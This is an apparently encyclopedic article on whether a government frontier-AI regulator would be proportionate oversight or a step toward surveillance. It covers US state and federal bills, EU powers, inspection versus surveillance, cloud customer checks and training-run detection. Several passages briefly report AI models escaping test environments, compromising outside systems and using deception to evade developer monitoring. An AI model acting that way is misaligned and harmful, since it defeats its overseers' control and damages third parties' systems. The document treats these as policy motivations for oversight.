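# A government regulator for frontier AI: proportionate oversight or a step toward surveillance

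## What an AI regulator would do, and what exists today

A regulator for frontier AI is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The powers that legislators have granted or proposed range from reading safety plans that companies write for themselves to examining a model before its public release or ordering a company to shut it down. Supporters often compare the idea to aviation safety, where a government agency must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. Critics expect the companies to capture the agency, or politicians to use it against firms they dislike. Some also fear that a state that inspects AI developers will eventually monitor computers and the people who use them.

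Several government bodies study AI safety but have no power to compel anyone. The specialist testing bodies in the United States and Britain, for example, test models by agreement with the companies or publish voluntary standards, so they advise companies rather than regulate them.

### Frontier models and training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing to produce and can power many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. This group changes quickly, and the report's examples for March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the leaders. The developer is the company that trains the model, not a bank or hospital that uses it or a software firm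 that builds on it.

Companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, and a phrase like "the most capable models" is too vague for that. Most legislators have therefore set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier law, SB 53, sets it at 10^26 operations (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. To reach it, a developer would have to run about 30,000 chips for three months, with each chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

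A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards. But compute measures what goes into a model, and a more efficient training method can produce the same abilities with less. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

Most proposals aim at only a few companies, for the practical reason that few can pay for training on this scale. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, described the target as "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and contrasted them with start-ups that the bill would leave alone. The narrow focus also has a safety reason, which is that any dangerous ability will probably appear first in the largest models. That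 reason holds only for a while, since later developers can reach the same ability more cheaply.

The dangers at issue are narrower than AI harms in general. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition excludes biased hiring software and lost jobs, however serious they may be.

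### The ladder of public powers

Public powers over developers form a rough ladder, from light to heavy.

| Power | What it lets an official see or do |
|---|---|
| Registration | See who trains frontier models, who owns the company and whom to call |
| Published safety plan | Read how a developer intends to find and reduce serious risks |
| Incident report | Learn of a theft, a loss of control or a serious harm within a fixed time |
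| Outside audit | Read an independent assessor's findings about the company |
| Inspection | Examine documents, staff and systems directly |
| Testing before release | Find out what a model can do before the public gets it |
| Licence | Withhold permission to train or release a model |
| Stop order | Suspend or restrict training, release or internal use |

The FRONTIER Act shows in detail how the lower rungs would work. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would list the company's names and offices, its main owners (for a private company, anyone with 5% or more) and three contact people. This requirement closely resembles a licence, except that the registration clause gives the official no ground for turning down a company that has filed a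 complete statement and paid its fee.

The same developer would have to publish a safety plan, or "frontier AI framework", covering the risk thresholds it uses, how it tests models against them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. The bill also requires the developer to follow its published plan, so the Attorney General could go to court over a broken promise that today might only embarrass the company.

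Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Reportable incidents would include unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The bill would require an outside auditor to check every year whether a developer had followed its own plan. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge whether the plan and the company's practice are good enough. A company that follows a weak plan would pass the compliance audit but could still fail this assessment.

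With inspection and stronger powers, officials no longer depend on what the company or its auditor tells them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an example of compulsory testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market. The clearest example of a power to issue stop orders is in the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, the act would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

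The ladder ranks these powers only roughly. Under a licence, a company must wait for official approval, which delays every model and lets a slow agency block a harmless product by doing nothing. A stop order leaves the company free until an official acts and gives reasons. It may go unused for years and burden careful companies very little, but it is the most drastic power of all when an agency uses it. Which of the two matters more depends on how often dangerous cases arise and whether officials can recognise them in time.

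### How the demand arose

Licensing, the strictest proposal, came early. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke their licences. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

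California then became the main testing ground. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a fairly demanding bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, the one by Bommasani and colleagues, endorsed no particular bill but favoured disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, under the motto "trust but verify". SB 53 followed in September 2025. Other states showed the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

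The politics of AI regulation changed after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had got out of a test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The kill switch bill appeared within days. By mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards written by government and compulsory independent audits. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*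 (Barrett, 2026).

By then the companies' own leaders were asking for rules again. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Baird (2026), a former counsellor to the US Commerce Secretary, notes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the heads of the major developers were calling for a slowdown and government regulation. Baird argues that industries do not normally lobby for their own regulation, and that when they do, the debate about whether government needs to act should be over.

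Warnings from people at AI companies are evidence about risk, because these people see unreleased models and could lose money by alarming the public. But a large company can also gain from regulation that smaller rivals struggle to afford, or from one federal rule that replaces several state laws. Companies might therefore call for a regulator out of concern about risk, commercial interest, or both, and their support doesn't settle which powers the regulator should have.

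### Who holds which power in December 2026

In the United States, the lighter forms of oversight exist at the state level. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents, with fines for violations. California assigned oversight to existing offices, with its emergency services agency receiving the reports and its attorney general enforcing the law. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets similar duties. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Mills reports that its disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027 and that it also requires third-party audits, which go beyond SB 53's requirements.

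California may go further. In September, Governor Newsom ordered work on independent oversight and a possible "kill switch", and the state's 18 November recommendations call for the state itself to set baseline standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not yet law.

The federal government has no AI regulator, but it does have a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026); many documents still use its previous name, CAISI. It developed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, as Baird points out, builds consensus standards and has no regulatory role. Developers work with federal testers through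 a voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless calls it a de facto licensing system.

Europe has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers under the EU's AI Act, The Next Web reported that month. These powers amount to inspection and a form of stop order, held by an existing institution. They may soon face their first serious test. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had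 disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October, so an investigation could also clarify the limits of the Commission's inspection powers.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, some of them before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. It can publish its findings and warn ministers, but it cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

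### The bills before Congress

Four proposals mark out the current American choices:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, with registration, safety plans, incident reports and audits; Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement* lists it as H.R. 9925, under deliberation.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, with safety frameworks, incident reports and a targeted emergency power; the bill text is still to come, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
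- **American AI Security Act.** Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 18 September; Mills reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release.
- **Cantwell framework.** Senator Maria Cantwell's principles of 7 October are not a bill; in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards and no covered model could come out before an independent audit had confirmed that it met them.

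None of these had become law by early December. The two introduced bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and lawyers at WilmerHale expect a sharp rise in legislative activity. Senate negotiators have also been drafting their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

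People who otherwise agree are divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan want a single national standard. Their earlier discussion draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and the coalition behind the ARI letter also wants states to be free to go further. If Congress overrides the states and then funds a weak federal office, the country could end up with less oversight than it has now.

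Whether a regulator is justified and how large it should be are separate questions, since someone can support a regulator and still want a very small one. The first depends on how serious the danger is, whether lighter tools would be enough, and how likely the regulator's powers are to spread from companies to the public. The second is about which developers it covers, what duties it imposes, how many staff it employs and what orders it may give.

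## What surveillance means, and how it differs from inspecting a company

Almost all regulation involves officials looking at something, so assessing the fear that an AI regulator will end up watching the public requires a definition of surveillance. In *Surveillance*, the sociologist David Lyon (2022) defines it as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" meant to influence, manage, protect or direct people. The purpose can be kind or hostile, so the definition covers both a health service that traces a disease from patient to patient and a secret police force.

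The definition covers only "personal details", which excludes the way a company tests its products. But surveillance doesn't require anyone to look at a particular person. Lyon describes how the concept grew from watching people directly to sorting them into categories, and then to collecting data about them continuously and automatically. Software that scores every user's messages for risk therefore counts as surveillance even if no human reads most of them.

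### Supervision, inspection, audit and incident reports

Supervision, as Lyon notes, means directing work as well as observing it. For a regulated company, it means ongoing official scrutiny of its own conduct, like a bank examiner's. Inspection is one of the supervisor's tools, while in an audit an outside professional does the checking. The FRONTIER Act would require a redacted audit report to be published, with copies for the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). An incident report comes from the company itself.

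These activities have more in common with surveillance than their names suggest. Van Loo (2019), in *The Missing Regulatory State*, defines regulatory monitoring as collecting information that an agency can force a business to provide, even when the agency suspects no particular wrongdoing. This is the normal way to regulate business in the United States, and agencies do it through site visits and remote reports. Of the nineteen large federal agencies that regulate business, only four rely more on lawyers than on monitors. The largest banks and nuclear facilities have resident monitors all year. This kind of inspection is as systematic and routine as surveillance, and American judges have used the word "surveillance" for both.

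Van Loo thinks this loose usage hinders regulators. He distinguishes surveillance from inspection by who collects the information and whether it concerns a person or a business. Police and intelligence agencies look for individuals who have broken the law, while regulators mostly look for failures by a company. Congress has repeatedly restricted police and intelligence agencies after scandals, but it has told regulators to monitor companies more closely. For example, after salmonella in food made an estimated 1,939 people seriously ill in 2010, Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration to inspect food producers more often.

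That history suggests that regulators are more likely to inspect too little than too much. It is weaker evidence about an AI regulator because an AI company, unlike a peanut butter factory, holds its customers' private conversations.

### Why governments want to see more

The political scientist James C. Scott argued that before a state can govern, people, land and property must be visible to officials in a standard form, which he called legibility. Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. An ambulance dispatcher needs a name that refers to only one road, so the state calls it Route 77.

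Scott writes that officials need the same visibility whether they are delivering welfare benefits or watching political enemies. Measurement can also change what people do. Until 1917, France taxed houses by their windows and doors, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building homes with as few openings as possible, which harmed their health over the long term. A compute threshold gives developers a similar incentive to plan training runs that stop just below it.

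A state that sees too little can also fail to protect people, as the economist Brad DeLong argued in reply to Scott in *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010). His example is the emperor Justinian, who tried in 542 to stop great landlords from hiring away his soldiers and using them to intimidate people on their estates. Justinian could not see what happened on the estates, so he could not protect the tenants. One of those landlords had also run Justinian's bureaucracy, which is an early case of the capture that critics of regulators fear. DeLong concludes that a state needs a clear view of society to restrain powerful private actors, but that a state with such a view can't protect people from its own fits of ideology.

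In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) applies Scott's idea to frontier models. Governments can buy a car, take it apart and test it against published science. They can't do this with a frontier model, because companies treat how they build it as a trade secret and no established science predicts what it will do. Most of what officials know about these models is what the companies have chosen to tell them. Hadfield argues that governments should get better information first, because they need it to settle the dispute about how dangerous the models are.

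Hadfield's remedy, first proposed with two colleagues in July 2023, is a national register. Developers would have to disclose a model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the sources of the data, the safety tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax records, and officials would use it to build expertise. The proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield chose that threshold because the government's knowledge ended there, not because she thought danger began there.

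This is a good, modest argument for registration. It doesn't depend on any estimate of catastrophic risk, and registration would require little from companies that should already have the information. But the proposal goes beyond disclosure. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model had a valid registration, so suspending the registration would work as an "off-switch", and the register would have some of the force of a licence.

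The checking could also create a privacy problem, depending on how it is done. Hadfield suggests that software might verify a model's status each time a buyer uses it. If each check queried a government server, the server could record which business used which model and when. The buyer's own software could instead check a signed list, which would verify the model's status without creating that record.

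### Five questions

Since the same information can help officials protect people or control them, it isn't enough to ask whether the government is collecting any. Five questions separate the cases better:

1. Whom does the measure observe: a company or private persons?
2. What does the observer see: conduct, metadata or content? Conduct is what an organisation does, such as running a safety test. Metadata is information about a communication or transaction, such as who contacted whom and when, and content is what they said.
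3. Is the observation targeted or bulk? Targeted observation covers a chosen party or a short list. Bulk observation covers everyone in a large group, most of whom have done nothing of interest.
4. May officials use the data for other purposes?
5. Can the observed party know about the observation and contest it?

The first answer matters most, because a measure that systematically observes private persons is surveillance by Lyon's definition, even if it has a good purpose and strong safeguards. The other four answers indicate how intrusive it is. Even collecting only metadata can be intrusive. Van Loo recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies built databases that let them scan the metadata of most citizens' email, phone and internet records without a warrant.

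An inspection that observes only a company is not surveillance of the public. It can still be expensive, badly run or politically motivated, but those are separate objections.

### Six cases

The table applies the questions to six measures that governments have adopted or that people have proposed or feared. For customer identification, chip location and chat scanning, the answers describe the basic idea, and a particular law could be better or worse.

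| Measure | Whom it observes | What the observer sees | Targeted or bulk | Other uses | Knowledge and challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register with ownership disclosure | Developer and its main owners | Identity, offices, ownership | Targeted: large developers | Anyone can reuse what the government publishes | Developer files it and can contest a penalty |
| Assessor inside a developer | Developer, and some staff | Mainly conduct; content if records include conversations | Targeted | Depends on the access agreement | Developer knows; users may not |
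| 72-hour incident report | Developer | Conduct around one event | Targeted | Wide, if the agency may share it | Developer writes it |
| Customer identification by a cloud provider | Businesses and individuals who rent computing | Identity and account metadata | Bulk: every covered customer | Possible unless the law forbids it | Customer knows of the check, perhaps not of later sharing |
| Chips that report their location | Whoever holds the chip | Location metadata | Bulk: every covered chip | Possible unless the law forbids it | Holder can know; a challenge needs a procedure |
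| Scanning of private chats with referral to police | Private persons | Content | Bulk | Yes: referral puts a private chat to police use | User may learn only afterwards, or never |

New York's RAISE Act contains rules for the register and the incident report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make rules under it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 and treats a developer above that threshold as large if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*.

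The registration section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), imposes much the same filing duty on large developers as the FRONTIER Act would. A privately held developer must name its 5% owners, including those of the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out their contacts' details. It can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, only after notice and a hearing.

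When an owner is a person, their stake is a personal detail, so the register contains some personal information. But it covers only a few people with large holdings, and it records who controls a company rather than how they live. The state also learns far less from it than it would from Hadfield's register, because the statutory list includes nothing about training data, safety tests or a model's abilities.

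The incident report is also short. *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the office's form to cover the date, why the event qualifies, a brief plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports too. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets and perhaps individuals. However, the office may pass them to other government bodies at its discretion, and the section doesn't confine those bodies to safety work. The register and the incident report share a weakness, which is that New York limits what the company must hand over more carefully than what officials may later do with it.

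A pilot that began in February 2026 shows what an inside assessor might see. The evaluation group METR examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. That text can reveal what an employee asked the model to do, so an assessor interested only in the model may still learn something about staff.

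Customer identification and chip location are the hardest to classify, because who is observed depends on which customers and chips the law covers. A rule that covered only customers renting enough computing to train a frontier model would observe mainly companies, but one that covered everyone with a cloud account would be surveillance of the public. Likewise, locating a chip in a data centre shows where a company keeps its equipment, while locating the same chip in a home computer could show where someone lives. Chat scanning is clearly surveillance, because it monitors what private persons write.

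### When a company's records contain its users' data

The strongest objection to a clean division between inspection and surveillance is that inspecting a company can expose the people who use its products. An AI developer's records may include users' questions about an illness, a divorce or a crime. An inspector who wants to know whether a model refuses to help with weapons has a good reason to read what people asked it. Hadfield, who supports registration, explains that outside testing isn't enough. Testers who use only the public interface can't tell how often real users send a particular kind of prompt, and fully understanding a model's behaviour requires data from its use by millions of people. A careful inspection of the company's conduct could therefore lead officials to read users' private content, possibly in bulk.

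Van Loo, writing about online platforms, calls this objection "a red herring". Regulators mostly need to see policies, procedures and code. When they need figures, they can ask the company to count, say, the complaints that contain a certain word, without receiving any user's records. If they need individual records, the company can replace names with random numbers. Federal law also limits how agencies share personal records and punishes officials who misuse them. Police and intelligence agencies have other ways of getting data from technology companies, so they rarely need a regulator's help.

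Privacy is also an argument for inspection, because the companies already hold the data and somebody has to check how they look after it. Privacy concerns can even be a pretext for weakening an agency. In 2017 Mick Mulvaney, a long-standing opponent of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, became its acting head and froze much of its data collection on privacy grounds. An inspector general later found that the bureau had not endangered consumers' privacy, and Mulvaney restored some of the collection.

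Van Loo is right that most inspection can do without personal data, but calling the objection a "red herring" goes too far for AI. Replacing names with numbers works reasonably well for a table of payments, but badly for a conversation in which someone mentions their employer, their town and their daughter's diagnosis. The point about police access is also weaker than it seems, because a second copy of sensitive data in a government office is a new risk even if the police could have obtained the first. Van Loo accepts that an unscrupulous executive could use such information against political opponents, but treats that as a problem of design, which for an AI regulator largely decides whether the objection succeeds.

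The objection matters most for the inside assessor. If the developer shares conversation logs, the assessor sees private individuals' content, probably without their knowledge. The federal Privacy Act wouldn't help much, because it binds government agencies, not private firms. The access agreement, or the law that requires access, would have to protect these people. It could require the developer to run searches itself and hand over only totals, allow an assessor to read a small sample on the developer's systems when totals are not enough, and forbid any other use of what the assessor reads.

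An incident report discloses less about users, since none of the four items in New York's ordinary report requires a user's name or messages. The risk comes from the developer's separate duty to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. When the danger comes from a particular user, the warning may have to identify that person. This is still a targeted disclosure about an emergency, far from scanning everyone's chats, but it means a company's report can also be a referral to the police.

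Stricter handling of a developer's files during an inspection would not change whether the register counts as surveillance, because the register contains no user records. It would not change the answer for customer identification, chip location or chat scanning either, because these collect information about customers, equipment holders or users directly.

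## How monitoring of computing and users would work

Rules for developers work only if officials know who the developers are. A company could evade these rules by renting computing under another name or buying smuggled chips, and the rules don't cover people who use a finished model to plan an attack. Governments have therefore considered identity checks on cloud customers, reports of large training runs, location checks on chips, and monitoring of chatbot users. The number of people each measure affects depends mostly on where legislators set the threshold.

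### Identity checks on cloud customers

The fullest American plan for identifying cloud customers is a January 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that every US provider of "infrastructure as a service" run a customer identification programme. These providers rent out servers, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The definition included free trials, content delivery networks and proxy services, but not domain name registration.

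The proposal was based on two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. The second, President Biden's order of October 2023, added foreign customers who rent computing to train powerful AI models. The proposal was meant to trace these foreign customers rather than to supervise AI companies in general.

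A provider would have collected each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would have needed the same details for anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control. The provider would then have determined which customers were foreign and verified their identities using documents or other evidence. If verification failed, it could have refused the account or watched it more closely while trying again to verify the customer. It would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, so that police could obtain them if the account came under suspicion.

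Only foreign customers had to prove who they were, but providers had to collect information from Americans too, because they can't tell who is foreign without asking everybody. The department asked for comments on whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, but it did not propose requiring this. It left national identity numbers out of the information to be collected because it thought them unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

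Most of this information would have stayed with the providers. The department would have received a description of each identification programme and an annual certificate that included how often the provider had failed to verify a foreign customer. That is much less intrusive than a government database of cloud customers, although the police can still ask for records that companies must keep for them.

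The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers the main cloud providers. The higher figure also includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the bureau expected that most did not resell cloud services. The number of customers affected would have been far larger, because the identification duty had no minimum size and applied even to a person renting one small server.

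The customer checks focus on foreigners partly because of their legal basis. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while Biden's order was in force, traces the checks to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law lets a president who has declared an emergency investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national. It excludes personal communications and "informational materials". A programme to verify the identity of every American cloud customer would probably need a different law.

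Several groups objected. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about making providers collect and disclose information about their users. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the rule "sweeping" and asked the department to reconsider it. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the goal but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier version had similarly argued that skilled hackers know how to get around identity checks.

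A hacker with a stolen credit card who needs one server for a week can evade identity checks much more easily than a company training a frontier model. Before renting out 30,000 chips for three months, a provider will have negotiated a contract and checked that the customer can pay. Identity checks therefore work best on the few largest customers, but they also add the least there because the provider already knows who those customers are. A front company could still hide the real customer, so checking ownership is more useful than checking a telephone number.

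President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposed rule as not enacted. Since the rescission, the government has used export controls to target cloud customers instead.

### How export control took over

The US government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud.

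Officials tried to narrow the gap in stages. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 treated it as a warning sign when cloud providers helped to train certain advanced models for companies based outside a list of approved countries. The Trump administration never enforced that rule. Instead, it warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for Chinese-headquartered companies might need a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as the compliance firm Kharon reported. Under a Federal Register (2026) rule of 15 January, some licences for selling chips to China require the recipient to run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

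The broadest measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. The rule exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social networks use, because the bureau does not think these systems pose the same threat.

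Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 760 chips would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California. The export rule therefore covers customers far smaller than any frontier developer, but almost no private individuals, who would have no use for hundreds of such chips.

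Computing in linked data centres counts together, so splitting work between buildings doesn't avoid the threshold. This could widen the checks, because if an operator must add up the computing of all its Chinese-owned customers, it needs to know who owns the small ones as well. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how computing is added up as the main issues for companies to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

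The new rule focuses less on individuals than the 2024 proposal did, but its consequences for companies are more serious. An operator mainly needs to know where a business customer has its headquarters, who owns it and how much computing it uses, and doesn't need the customer's files. But the penalty for a mistake could be severe, and Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Cautious operators may therefore collect more information than the rule requires.

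IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June to let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Customers could be reported without their agreement, so a bill of this kind needs a clear definition of suspected misuse even though it does not require providers to report.

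The least revealing form of customer identification would cover only customers who rent a lot of computing, perhaps more than 1,000 advanced chips at once. The provider could ask for their legal name, headquarters and controlling owners, keep the answers itself, and tell the government only about customers who need a licence. This rule would suit frontier AI better than cybercrime, because it would miss a hacker with a small account, which was the original concern in 2021.

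### Reports of large training runs

Knowing who rents the chips doesn't reveal how they are used, so the 2024 proposal would also have required providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's purchase could let it train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, but not the training data or the model.

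The proposal set no fixed compute threshold and left the technical conditions to later notices. It also prevented providers from claiming ignorance by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer that awareness from such avoidance.

A provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files, starting with the bill. A run of 30,000 chips for three months uses about 65 million chip-hours, which would cost around $130 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, the bill also gives a ceiling:

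65 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations

The actual figure is lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of peak speed, the run comes to about 10^26 operations, and at 20%, half that. The bill can therefore show that a small customer is below the threshold, but not exactly when a large one crosses it. Lower-precision arithmetic makes the estimate even less certain, because it lets the same chip do more operations a second.

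Electricity use and network traffic help distinguish training from other work. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the example run needs about 42 megawatts day and night. During conventional training, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results, while relatively little data enters or leaves the building. A service that answers customers' questions instead has outside traffic that rises and falls with the time of day.

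These patterns can be misleading. In reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those attempts looks much like answering customers. A large scientific simulation can be mistaken for training because it can also keep thousands of chips busy and synchronised. A developer could hide the size of a run by dividing it among several providers, each of which would see only its own share. Slow connections between sites would make the training less efficient, however. The largest developers may own their data centres, leaving no outside provider to report anything.

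A provider's estimate is therefore more useful for deciding which customers to question than for proving a violation. The next step is to ask the customer whether it is training a frontier model and whether it has registered. If it has registered, the regulator needs nothing more from the provider. If the customer refuses to answer or denies training one, an auditor could ask for the training logs.

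Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that auditors of the largest data centres could receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. One method he describes is to send a cryptographic challenge, in effect a puzzle, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

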